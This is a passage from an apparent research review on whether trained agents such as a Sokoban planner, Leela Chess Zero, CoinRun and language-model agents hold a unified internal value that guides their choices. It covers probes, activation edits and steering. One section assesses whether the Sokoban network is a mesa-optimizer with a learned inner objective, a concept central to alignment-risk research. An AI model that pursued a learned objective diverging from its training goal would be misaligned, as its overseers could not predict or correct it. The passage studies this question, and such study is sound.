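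A probe that saw only each channel's average over the board did almost as well as the whole-board probe, at 95.2 to 99.5%. Averaging over squares is much like counting the active ones, so the researchers conjecture that the critic counts the squares in the plan. That would work well in Sokoban. For example, if one box is left and the plan has six steps, the count gives 11 − 0.6 = 10.4, the correct undiscounted return. The later paper repeats the conjecture for the path channels.

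The conjecture is still unproven, because other averages, such as the number of boxes still off their targets, also predict return. A direct test would add active squares to a route and check whether the value estimate falls by the expected amount. If the conjecture is right, the network works out its plan first and derives the value from it, whereas a unified value would determine the plan.

### One score, many local ones, or a procedure

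The weights contain no known step that adds up the value of a whole plan and compares it with another plan's value. Together with the failed search for plan values and the 13-square route, this is fairly good evidence that the network does not choose between routes by a global score.

The evidence is weaker for choices between boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues report that the agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves a second and then returns to the first, which saves steps. They cannot explain when it switches. Small changes, such as moving the agent by one square, can also change its plan in ways that do not match the best solution. A global score would be most useful for deciding the order of the boxes, because placing one box can block another. The channels that the researchers could not label, or the combined path channels, might contribute to such a score.

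The network could also be described as having many local scores, one for each direction at each square. This describes the competition between routes reasonably well, since the strongest activation tends to win, but the scores are poor candidates for values. Their size depends on whether a route runs straight and how long it has been growing. When two routes are equally good, "down" can beat "right" simply because its self-strengthening weights are larger. This account also gives no meaning to comparing activations on different boxes' routes.

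The internal version of the sweetening test could easily give a misleading result on this network. If researchers raised the activation of one of two equal routes, the competition between them would probably amplify the difference until that route won. The result would look like indifference on a single scale. Yet shortening one route, which improves the outcome itself, helps that route win only if it then connects sooner. For this agent, it would be better to change the route than to edit the activation.

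The third description, a procedure that yields good choices without a global score, fits the evidence best. The network builds routes, removes those that fail and keeps whichever is established first. In ordinary levels, this tends to produce the same choices as comparing returns would. The path channels aren't separate drives, because each favors a direction, such as pushing boxes left, rather than an outcome, and all the routes serve the same outcome, a box on a target.

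In Sokoban, as in Heist, the agent never has to trade one good for another, because every box earns the same reward. Researchers could retrain the network with red boxes worth 3 and blue boxes worth 1, then build levels where only one box can reach a target. If the network had learned a value, the difference in reward should appear in some quantity that also responds to the number of steps. If it had only learned to start red routes earlier or grow them faster, giving the blue route a head start should reverse the choice.

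The architecture also matters. A 3 × 3 kernel moves information one square at a time, so information travels shorter routes sooner, and the network can favor them without measuring their length. A transformer lacks this mechanism because any position can draw on any other directly. The 2024 study found that a probe could read future pushes from a ResNet, a convolutional network with no memory between steps, about as well as from the DRC. So plans are not unique to recurrent networks, but the probe does not show how the ResNet chooses between routes.

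### Whether the network is a mesa-optimizer

Taufeeque and colleagues also claim that their network is a mesa-optimizer, and that it settles whether such agents exist. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* for a trained model that is itself an optimizer. On their definition, an optimizer searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". They call a mesa-optimizer's objective function the mesa-objective. It may differ from the base objective, which in reinforcement learning is generally the expected return.

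The definition concerns what happens inside a system, regardless of its behavior. In Hubinger and colleagues' example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but doesn't search for ways to do so. They distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioral objective, which an observer would infer from a system's actions. Even a bottle cap has a trivial behavioral objective, which rewards it for doing whatever it does. This is close to the reward τ log π, which fits any policy by restating it.

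The Sokoban network meets the first half of the definition fairly well. It holds several candidate routes at once, extends them with a partial model of the game, drops the ones that fail and chooses among the rest. The 2024 study found no simultaneous plans and no mechanism for choosing between them, which was part of the reason for doubting that the network searches, but the later paper found both.

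The second half is harder to satisfy. Taufeeque and colleagues identify the path activations as the learned value function, and note that it differs harmlessly from the training reward because it ignores the penalty for each step. In their list of what a search algorithm needs, a value function is whatever finally chooses between plans, and the path activations do that. But if anything that chooses between plans counts as an objective, then so does the bias toward "down", and describing the network's objective only restates how it selects plans.

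A more charitable reading is that the objective is a pass-or-fail test of whether a route connects a box to a target. The 7-square and 13-square routes would both pass, so speed and strength would decide between them. This fits the behavior well, and Bush and colleagues describe connecting boxes to targets as the agent's apparent goal. They found that the network kept drawing such routes even in levels where they had removed the agent. But no single part of the network represents the test, which is spread over the marks at targets, the negative activations at walls and the competition between directions, so "explicitly represented" is too strong.

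The network can therefore be called a "learned planner", but it is a "mesa-optimizer" only on a loose reading of "objective". Hubinger and colleagues assume that internal search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but they say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. The Sokoban network is a reason to doubt that search is sufficient, because the network searches, yet its choice between two routes can depend on how much of each was already drawn.

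## Tracing future moves in a chess network

The open-source chess program Leela Chess Zero uses a transformer network, which can't choose between plans by which one connects first, as the Sokoban network does. Researchers have found that the network represents moves it would play later and that these representations affect its next move. They have not found a score for the positions those moves lead to.

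### A network trained to imitate search

The network gives each of the 64 squares its own set of activations, as a language model does for each token of text. In every layer, components called attention heads move information between squares. After 15 layers, a policy head scores each legal move using only the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. A value head outputs the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss.

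In normal play, Leela surrounds this network with a search like AlphaZero's. For each move a in a position s, the search stores the policy head's probability P, the number of visits N, and the average value Q of the positions it has reached through that move. A position's value is its win probability minus its loss probability. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, give the rule for what to explore next. The search follows the move with the highest

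Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(total visits) / (1 + N(s, a))

where c sets the weight on exploration. Suppose c is 2 and the search has made 9 visits. A quiet move with P = 0.6, 8 visits and Q = 0.1 scores 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. A sacrifice with P = 0.1, 1 visit and Q = 0.8 scores 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, so the search explores the sacrifice.

When the search reaches a new position, it evaluates that position and passes the value back along the moves that led there. At each step, it reverses the sign, because what is good for one player is bad for the other, and averages the result into that move's Q. This is called backing up an evaluation.

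Leela's training data come from games the program plays against itself using this search. Training adjusts the policy head to match how often the search visited each move, and the value head to match the result of the game. The network in these studies learned from games played by an earlier network, so it learned by imitation rather than in the usual reinforcement-learning loop. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes the same procedure for a newer Leela network. The search that produced the data compared moves by their backed-up evaluations, but a network could learn to copy the search's choices without making that comparison internally.

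Chess is an easy case for a unified value. Winning a queen or protecting the king matters only because it changes the likely result, so one number can rank all positions if a draw counts as half a win. Finding such a number in Leela would therefore be weak evidence that an agent that has to balance food against danger also has one, though failing to find one in Leela would be more surprising.

### Signs of a later move

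In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without search, so it chose each move in a single pass. It is still a strong player this way. A bot using only the policy of a slightly smaller Leela network reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then moves to h4 and gives checkmate. The rook's move is the third, counting both players' moves.

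They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles that each have a single winning line. They discarded any puzzle in which a much smaller Leela network gave more than 10% probability to one of the player's correct moves, since simple patterns might be enough to solve it. Of the rest, they kept those in which the large network gave each of these moves at least 50% and the opponent's reply was fairly obvious. This left about 22,500 puzzles. In 83% of them, up from 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects below are generally stronger in these puzzles.

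The first experiment used resampling. For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board, such as adding a pawn, that spoiled the correct move for the large network but hardly affected the small network's output. They then copied the activations of one square in one layer from the altered board into a run on the original board. In layer 10, copying the square where the third move lands lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among 61 other squares in each puzzle averaged 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

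One attention head, L12H12, often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square, which in the example is from h4 to g6. A head's attention is a grid of 64 × 64 numbers, one for each pair of squares. Setting only this pair's number to zero lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting all the other 4,095 numbers to zero at once had a much smaller effect.

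In some other heads, attention follows the way a particular type of piece moves. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads among the network's 360. If the third move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads could compute what it would attack from there. To test this, the researchers blocked information from leaving the third move's destination square through the heads for that type of piece. They left the link to the piece's starting square intact so that the network could still represent the move. This lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles that continue beyond the third move. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

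A probe trained to predict where the third move lands, given where the first move lands, reached 92% accuracy after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached 15% on a network with random weights. The interventions are stronger evidence that the network uses this information.

### Longer lines and alternative lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these experiments to the seventh move, which is the player's fourth. Probes became less accurate for later moves, and for the seventh they did only slightly better than probes on a random network. Resampling the seventh move's square had only a small effect. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is about as far as the network looks ahead.

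The mechanisms depend heavily on the pattern of moves in the line. L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures on the square where the first move landed and the third move lands elsewhere. It also matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while another head in the same layer is more active when it does not. The same capture pattern can engage L12H12 later in a line, for example when the opponent captures where the third move landed and the fifth move lands elsewhere. The network has therefore learned something more general than a separate rule for each move number, but less general than a single procedure for every line.

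The opponent's moves are harder to trace than the player's. Probes can often predict them, but resampling the activations at their target squares has little direct effect unless the player also moves there. Jenner and colleagues suggest this may be because the replies in their puzzles are so obvious. This gap in the evidence matters when looking for a representation of value, because how good a line is depends on the opponent's best reply.

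Cruz also looked for signs that the network considers alternative lines. Out of about 4 million puzzles, 609 met strict conditions. Among other requirements, the network had to give each of two first moves at least 30% probability and be confident about how each line would continue. Resampling the third move's square in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. Information about both lines therefore affects the policy, as we would expect if the network considers both.

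This does not show that the network compares the lines' values. Probabilities sum to one, so lowering one move's probability raises the probability of the rest. Suppose two moves have 45% each and all others share 10%. Lowering one move's score by 1 raises the other to 63%, even if nothing in the network connects the two lines. L12H12 appeared to handle the two lines independently. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also reports parallel reasoning in Leela and describes it as consistent with the design of Leela's policy head.

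### Look-ahead or long patterns

Skeptics argue that the network may only recognize patterns that span several moves. Jenner debated this in the comments on a post with the same title as the paper, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. In the skeptics' view, the network learns in training that a knight move to g6 is often good when the black king is on h8 and a rook can reach the h-file. It then learns exceptions, such as when a black bishop can drop back to h6 and block the check. The network would still need information about whether the rook can reach h4, so disrupting its activations for that square would spoil its choice of move even if it never worked through the sequence.

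Jenner replied that memorizing one position and running a fully general search are two ends of a continuous range, and placed Leela somewhere in the middle. The attention heads are evidence against memorization, because the network uses them across many different positions.

The skeptic proposed an experiment to separate the two accounts. Researchers would train a network both to choose moves and to predict forced checkmates, but leave one tactical theme out of the checkmate examples. If the network looks ahead, it should still predict checkmates with that theme, because it has learned the moves and can evaluate the positions they lead to. Jenner expected a network to pass if the theme was narrow, but was less sure about a broad theme such as all back-rank mates. Success would also depend on how much computation the two outputs shared, so passing would not settle which account is right.

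A skeptic ran a different test, on 1,895 composed chess problems with only one winning first move. The network found that move in slightly more than half of them. It solved longer checkmates more often than short ones, though they should have been harder if it was looking ahead. For the checkmates it solved, its predicted probability of winning was about 40%, whatever their length, which is far lower than a player who had found a forced win would give. For those it missed, the figure was about 30%.

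Jenner thought these problems were so hard that the network often found the first move by luck, which is why the 2024 study discarded puzzles that a weak network could solve. But Jenner also thought it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength and most of the network's parameters store knowledge and patterns.

Later measurements by Sandmann and colleagues support Jenner on the choice of puzzles. They selected puzzles by similar criteria, and the network's average win probability was 63.0% in the 23,601 it solved. The average was 21.6% in 8,648 puzzles where the correct move ranked first in some intermediate layer but not in the output. The network's move choice and evaluation are therefore more closely related on these puzzles than on the composed problems.

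### From a future move to a score

A network could use future moves without evaluating the positions they lead to. To choose a move by backed-up evaluation, it would have to represent a later move, score the resulting position, and use that score to choose its current move.

The 2024 experiments establish that the network represents future moves. The piece-movement heads suggest part of how it might evaluate the resulting positions, since they seem to work out what a piece could do from its future square, but listing the squares a piece attacks does not score the position. The attention head L12H12 passes information from the third move back to the first, but nobody has shown whether that information is a score or only a signal that the first move makes the third possible.

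In Filan's interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner acknowledged that the experiments do not distinguish between two explanations. The network might represent an attractive checkmate and choose a move that prepares it, or it might consider several moves and rate each by its best follow-up. Jenner's team also had no edit that made the network switch to a different move of their choice. Subtracting the probe's direction often hurt performance, but so did other changes of similar size.

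The most suggestive evidence is an unpublished test that Jenner described in the interview. In a few puzzles with two winning first moves, blocking one left the network's evaluation high, while blocking both made it fall. A backed-up evaluation would behave this way, because a position is worth as much as its best move. But so would two separate checkmate detectors, if either could raise the predicted chance of winning. The test also measured the value head, not the choice of move.

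Sandmann and colleagues checked whether the value head's output matches the positions one move later. If the policy π chooses the next move m, the value of a position should equal

V(s) = Σₘ π(m|s) · V(s after m)

They ran the network separately on each resulting position and averaged its predictions.

| Puzzles | Win probability now | Average after the policy's moves | After the correct move |
|---|---|---|---|
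| Solved | 63.0% | 70.4% | 88.6% |
| Correct move lost before the output | 21.6% | 23.0% | 75.6% |

The first two columns are fairly close, as they would be if the network backed up evaluations by one move. But both heads learn from the same games, so their outputs could match without either head using the other. The columns are also averages over thousands of puzzles, which could be close even if the individual predictions were not.

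The last column is more informative. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the puzzles in the second row, the search put 93.1% of its visits on the correct move. An evaluation that assumed such good play should be close to 75.6%, far above the network's 21.6%. The network's accurate assessment of the later position evidently doesn't fully reach the value head.

### Correct moves that the last layers override

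The puzzles in the second row also show how the policy can go wrong. Sandmann and colleagues found these puzzles, which they call "forgotten", by switching off the contributions of later layers and reading the policy at each depth. About 87% involve a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network's final choice is a quiet move instead.

Look-ahead seems to work normally in these positions. Resampling the third move's square still lowers the probability of the correct first move, and a probe can read the third move with up to 79% accuracy. In 97.0% of the puzzles, the value head gives a higher win probability after the correct move than after the move the network chose. The network evaluates these later positions only when it receives them as input, so this doesn't prove that it computes a score and then fails to use it.

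The researchers suspected that a learned preference for safe play overrides the solution. They measured safety with hand-written formulas from Stockfish 8, an older chess engine, and found that later layers increasingly favored moves that protect the player's king and reduce the opponent's threats. They then computed a steering vector for the policy's tendency to reduce threats and steered against it in layer 13. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 newly solved and 129 lost. Steering with random vectors helped much less.

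The network's caution behaves somewhat like a drive, since researchers can weaken it and get the network to choose a different kind of move. But a single evaluation that gave safety too much weight in these positions would respond the same way. Sandmann and colleagues do not trace how the network implements the preference, so the result shows that caution is a separable influence on its choices, but not whether that influence enters a common score.

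### How to test for backed-up scores

An experiment could change the value of a line without changing its moves. Researchers could start with positions where two first moves are about equally likely, then make pairs of boards on which the third move of one line captures either a rook or a knight. After checking with a probe that the network represents the same third move on both boards, they would copy the activations at the capture square from one board to the other. If the network passes a score back to the first move, that move should become more likely when the activations come from the board with the rook. Blocking attention between the capture square and the first move's destination square should reduce the effect.

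A learned preference for capturing rooks could pass this test, so the researchers would also need to test other kinds of gain, such as a safer king or a pawn close to promotion. They could match these gains by how much each raises the value head's prediction when the network is given the final position. If the network uses a common scale, equal increases should shift its choice of move by about the same amount.

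The clearest sign of backing up would be a correct response to the opponent's options. Suppose the opponent has two replies, worth 0.6 and 0.2 to the player. A good opponent chooses the second, so the line is worth 0.2. Raising the 0.6 to 0.9 should have little or no effect on the player's choice, while lowering it to 0.1 should make the line less attractive. A network that just favored moves with promising follow-ups would respond to both changes. The existing puzzle sets are unsuitable for this test because the researchers selected positions with one obvious reply.

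## What value heads encode and whether policies use it

Leela's policy head and value head share 15 layers, yet they can favor different moves. The presence of a value head is therefore no evidence that an agent's policy evaluates anything, and the head outputs a single number only because it was built to. It is still worth asking what goes into that number and whether the policy depends on the same evaluation.

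### What AlphaZero's evaluation responds to

An early detailed answer to the first question came from chess. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, followed AlphaZero's network through a million training steps. At intervals, they fitted a simple formula to the value head's output v:

v ≈ tanh(w·c + b)

Here c is a list of features that an ordinary program can compute from the position, w gives their weights, and tanh maps their weighted sum to a value between −1 and 1. The formula was fitted to 100,000 positions from human games and tested on 30,000 others.

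The first list of features contained the differences between the players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After about 128,000 steps, the weights approached the values that beginners learn, in which a queen is worth about nine pawns. The second list contained six scores from the Stockfish 8 engine. Material began to predict the value output at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at 32,000 or later. Control of space became predictive late and had a low weight.

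Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, compared games between saved versions of AlphaZero before seeing these results. He thought the main gain between 16,000 and 32,000 steps was in judging material, and the next was in king safety. This matches the order in the regression. AlphaZero's search uses the value head, so we expect changes in the evaluation to affect its play.

The regression describes the network's output, not how the network computes it, and it assumes fixed exchange rates between pieces. If a pawn has a weight of 0.2 and a queen 1.8, an extra pawn raises the value by 0.20 in a level position but by only 0.02 for a player who is already a queen ahead. Nine pawns still offset a queen in every position, because the formula uses the same weights throughout.

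McGrath and colleagues also trained probes on the layers the two heads share. After 10 of the 20 layers, a probe could explain more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. Something close to an overall evaluation is therefore available to the policy head, though the probes don't show that the policy head uses it. Threats and material imbalance were easier to read in earlier layers than in later ones. The network may combine them into something else and then discard them, as it would if it were building a single evaluation, or it may encode them in a way that a linear probe can't read.

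### Coins and hazards in CoinRun

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) also edited their agent's network. The agent played CoinRun, a game in which it dodges enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin at the end of each level. The agent is rewarded only for reaching the coin, so the value head estimates the chance of finishing the level, discounted slightly for the time it takes.

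They used integrated gradients to find out which objects affected this estimate. This method scales a hidden layer's activations from zero to their actual levels and adds up how much the value changes with each one. Coins generally raised the value and hazards lowered it.

The method would produce a list of separate contributions for any network, even one that responds only to combinations of features. Suppose the value rises by 0.10 only if a coin is in view *and* the path is clear. The method assigns 0.05 to each fact, although neither raises the value alone. Hilton and colleagues also found some contributions with unexpected signs. They suggest this happens when features tend to occur together. If the value should rise by 2 points at the end of a level, where there is a coin near a long wall, the network could add 1 for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall.

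They then changed the weights of the next layer so that it ignored the pattern for one type of hazard, and ran each network on 10,000 levels.

| Network | Failed at a buzzsaw | Failed at an enemy moving left | Failed at an enemy moving right | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
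| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The edits were precise but incomplete. Making the buzzsaws invisible caused far more failures than the edits did, so the network must have other ways of detecting them.

Hilton and colleagues found these patterns by analyzing the value head, and removing them changed what the agent did. The edited layer feeds both the value head and the policy head, so the result shows that both rely on the same hazard detectors, but not that the policy uses the value. The agent could have a separate reflex for each hazard, or a single evaluator that lost one of its inputs in the edit. The cheese vector result in the maze study is ambiguous in the same way.

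In two cases the value was wrong for one step. It rose from 95% to 98% when the network mistook part of the background for a coin, and fell from 94% to 85% when it mistook the agent itself for a buzzsaw. Neither error affected the agent's behavior. We would expect this if the policy ignores the value, but such brief errors might not have changed the best move anyway.

The value head assigns value to coins, but that doesn't show that the policy pursues them either. In a slightly different version of the game, Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, and their agents generally ran past it.

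### Testing a critic with altered scenes

*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) studies a critic trained on Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional Minecraft. The agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, plus or minus 0.1 for each point of health it gains or loses. The researchers changed one or two things in a scene and checked whether the critic's predictions changed as an expert would expect.

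| Expected pattern | How often it held |
|---|---|
| A late-game inventory lowers the value, in both early and late scenes | 89.1% |
| A diamond with an iron pickaxe has a higher value than either alone or neither | 95.6% |
| Iron with a stone pickaxe has a higher value than either alone or neither | 87.7% |
| A ripe plant has a higher value than an unripe one | 99.3% |
| Nearby water adds most value when health and water are both low | 82.3% |
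| Nearby food adds most value when health and food are both low | 83.2% |

Random predictions would pass the plant test half the time and the others about a quarter of the time. The critic seems to use the inventory to track progress. An agent that carries many tools has already earned most of the available rewards, so its expected return is low.

The diamond test is weaker than its score suggests. The agent needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond, and the researchers take the result as evidence that the critic has learned this rule. But a critic that added one fixed bonus for a diamond and another for a pickaxe would also give the highest value to the two together. It would be better to test whether a diamond adds more value when the agent has the pickaxe.

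The water and food tests make this kind of comparison by measuring how much nearby water or food adds to the predicted return at different levels of need. A unified value should depend on need in this way. But a critic's training pushes it toward the same pattern, so the result doesn't tell us whether the policy weighs food and water in the same way.

The agent's behavior hints that its policy might use the critic's value estimate. In 69.0% of 10,000 episodes, the agent ended the game by walking into lava. Dying this way carries no penalty, whereas losing health reduces reward, so it can be the better choice once most achievements are done. With a discount factor of 0.99, losing a point of health now and regaining it 20 steps later is worth −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99²⁰ = −0.018. In 71.8% of cases, the critic predicted a negative return just before the agent entered the lava. When Naderi and colleagues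 added a penalty of 2 for dying, the behavior disappeared.

This match could arise even if the policy doesn't use the critic's output. During training, the critic's estimates would have made walking into lava more probable in such states, and the trained policy could then respond directly to its food, water and energy levels, at least one of which was nearly always low. The negative predictions are also slightly odd, because a critic estimates the return under the agent's actual policy, and the correct value is zero if the agent is certain to enter the lava on its next step.

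### Why a shared trunk is not a shared evaluation

In the CoinRun network, the two heads share everything except their final weights. The last shared layer has 512 activations, h, and the outputs are

V = w·h + b and scoreᵢ = uᵢ·h + cᵢ

with one score for each of nine actions. Unless w happens to be a weighted sum of the nine uᵢ, some changes to h will alter the value and leave every action score exactly the same. For example, one activation might encode how far away the goal is and another whether it lies to the left or right. The value head could read the first and the policy head the second. The heads would then share a trunk but no evaluation.

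*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) gives an example from Ninja, one of 16 games in the Procgen benchmark. Two levels begin with the same layout but different backgrounds, and in both the agent should move right. One level takes a standard agent 24 steps and the other takes 50. The goal is worth 10, so with a discount factor of 0.999 the starting values are 9.76 and 9.51. To predict these values, the network has to learn which background goes with the longer level, even though this doesn't affect the best move.

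Hilton and colleagues saw similar memorization when they trained CoinRun agents on only 100 levels. The value rose smoothly through each level, as if the network had memorized how many steps were left, and its features responded mainly to irrelevant background objects. The agents completed nearly all the training levels but only 62% to 64% of new ones.

Raileanu and Fergus therefore trained separate networks for the policy and the value. Separation alone works badly because the policy's own training signal is noisy and the value signal helps the policy network learn useful features. So they also trained the policy network to predict the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average. The advantage of moving right can be the same in a short level and a long one.

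How much to separate the policy and value networks depends on the game. Nafi, Ali and Hsu (2024), in *Analyzing the Sensitivity to Policy-Value Decoupling in Deep Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, compared networks that shared all 15 convolutional layers, the first 10, the first 5 or none. They trained each on 200 levels of every Procgen game and tested it on new levels. Sharing the first 10 layers gave the best interquartile mean, an average that leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores. Full separation gave a slightly higher ordinary mean, and sharing only 5 layers did worse than sharing 10.

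Plunder, a game of shooting at pirate ships, was the main exception, because only full separation worked there. A timer on the screen shows how long the episode will last, which helps to predict the return but not to choose a target. Heat maps suggested that the policy in the network with 10 shared layers responded mainly to the whole timer, while the fully separate policy responded mainly to the timer's end and the enemy ships. Nafi and colleagues think that value training made the first policy respond to the timer. However, the fully separate networks also predicted advantages and trained in alternating phases, so separation may not explain the whole difference.

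These comparisons show that a policy can perform well, and sometimes better, without access to the critic's features. A separate policy network might still learn its own evaluation.

### What separate actors and critics learn

In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) examined what actors and critics represent when they are separate networks. They illustrate the expected difference with an agent that accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line. The best action depends only on whether the current part is defective, so the actor needs to distinguish just two cases. The value, however, depends on how many parts are left. If each correct decision earns 1 and there is no discounting, the value is 10 when a defective part is the first of ten and 1 when it is the last, but the agent should reject the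 part either way.

They trained three actor-critic algorithms on the Procgen games, with the actor and critic either sharing a network or using separate ones. They then estimated the mutual information between each network's activations and several quantities. Mutual information measures how much knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about a quantity. For value, they used the discounted rewards the agent went on to collect. The table shows how the results for PPO, the most standard of the three algorithms, change when the networks are separate rather than shared.

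| Information about | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| Value | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one observation to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two observations are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The actor and critic clearly specialized, except on value. The actor's information about value rose almost as much as the critic's, even though the actor was separate and was not trained to predict value.

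Garcin and colleagues attributed the rise to the observations the agents collected, which contained more information about value when the actor and critic had separate networks. The critic still influences what a separate actor observes during training, because its estimates determine which actions training reinforces. The actor's share of the available value information hardly changed, at 89.3% in the shared network and 90.1% in the separate actor. Its share of the information about the level fell from 65.2% to 52.3%.

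A separate actor can therefore encode about 90% of the available value information without being trained to predict value. Observations that show the goal and the hazards are also highly predictive of future reward, so an actor that encodes these objects to choose actions will encode value information too. Finding value information in a policy network is very weak evidence that the policy evaluates anything, and value probes in language models call for the same caution.

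A policy network may group states with similar rewards even without training. McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*, plotted the activations of networks that control a robot arm. In a network with random weights, states with similar rewards lay close together if another network had first compressed the camera images. A random network given raw images did not show this grouping, so it must have come from the compressed input.

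Value information may also fade before the network chooses an action. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) probed robot policies that build on vision-language models, which developers usually train to imitate demonstrations. The probes could rank states by value even when the states came from the same task and time step. They could not do this from one type of representation, and the paper suggests that the signal is lost where the network prepares to predict its action. If so, the policy may have already used the value information, or it may never have needed it.

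A more informative test would change how much value information the actor holds. Garcin and colleagues did this indirectly by giving the actor extra training objectives. When they trained it to predict changes in the environment, it generally held less value information, yet performance tended to improve in two of the three algorithms. Another objective, which arranges activations by differences in value, mostly increased value information and generally hurt performance. However, those two algorithms train the actor to predict value by design, and this helped when the batches of data were large and varied.

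Policies did not always do worse when they had less information about value. We might have expected them to do so every time if they chose actions by consulting an internal value. But the objectives also changed other things and never removed all the value information, so a policy could still have consulted what was left.

### Does the policy choose the highest-valued state?

Before publishing the maze study, the researchers asked people to predict how often the mouse's most probable move would lead to the square with the highest value. The study doesn't report the answer, and no later study seems to have run this test on the maze network.

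For this test, researchers would draw the maze as it would look after each open move from a square and run the value head on each image. They would score each move as r + γV(s′), so that moving onto the cheese counts as 10 even though the episode ends there. They would then check whether the policy head gives the highest-scoring move the highest probability.

The agreement rate should be compared with chance. Random scores would agree with the policy half the time in a corridor with two open directions and a third of the time at a junction with three. Averaging over the whole maze would also hide the results at the most interesting squares, where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate.

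Some disagreement might also mean only that the critic is imprecise. When the cheese is 20 steps away, a correct move leaves it 19 steps away and a wrong one leaves it 21. With the training discount factor of 0.999, the resulting squares are worth 9.81 and 9.79, so an error of a few hundredths could reverse their order. Researchers could check this by testing whether agreement rises with the gap between the predicted values.

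In the training mazes, the policy and the value head would agree even if neither influenced the other, because a competent policy heads for the cheese and an accurate value head gives higher values to squares closer to it. Mazes with the cheese outside its training region would be a better test. If the value head favored the route to the cheese while the policy headed for the corner, the policy could not be choosing moves by that value, though it might still use some other internal score. If both favored the corner, they might share an evaluation or just rely on the same features of the corner.

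In the puzzles where the last layers of the chess network Leela override the correct move, the value head nearly always rates the position after that move above the position after the move the network chose. So the policy head doesn't always pick the move that the value head would rate highest. But Sandmann and colleagues selected these puzzles because the policy got them wrong, so disagreement between the two heads could be far rarer in ordinary positions.

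To test whether the policy uses a value or merely agrees with it, researchers would have to edit the value and see whether the policy responds. They would first have to find activations that predict the value of each neighboring square. They could then run the mediation test by raising the predictions for the cheese and corner routes by equal amounts. Editing the value head's output would not work, because the policy never receives it. Editing the current state's value inside the network would not be enough either, because that value does not rank the available moves.

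## Value signals inside language-model agents

Researchers have tried to edit the values of individual actions in language models. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied three open-weight models acting as agents: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B. At each step, the model reads a text description of its situation and writes one action.

One environment was a 5 × 5 grid in which the agent had 24 steps to reach a goal. It could see only the four neighboring squares, but the prompt listed everything it had seen so far. The other was WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent searched and clicked for up to 15 steps and earned a reward between 0 and 1, depending on how well its purchase matched an instruction. The agents were not very good at either task. The smaller Qwen model reached the goal in only 12.6% of grids and got stuck moving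 back and forth in 81.2%.

### A probe that ranks actions better than the agent

In the grid, Luo and colleagues defined the value of a move as minus the number of steps that would remain after it. They counted these steps along the shortest route on the part of the map the agent had seen, treating unseen squares as free. They then trained a linear probe to predict the values of all four moves from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything.

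Exact values can't be computed in the shop, so the researchers estimated them. On pages where the model might click on any of several products, they let it continue 40 times from each click and averaged the final rewards. They then used a linear classifier to predict, from the activations at two product names, which product had the higher average.

| Model | Both right | Only probe right | Only policy right | Both wrong |
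|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen 7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS 20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen 32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Shop, Qwen 7B | 40.4% | 43.9% | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| Shop, GPT-OSS 20B | 42.5% | 39.8% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| Shop, Qwen 32B | 40.4% | 39.8% | 9.5% | 10.3% |

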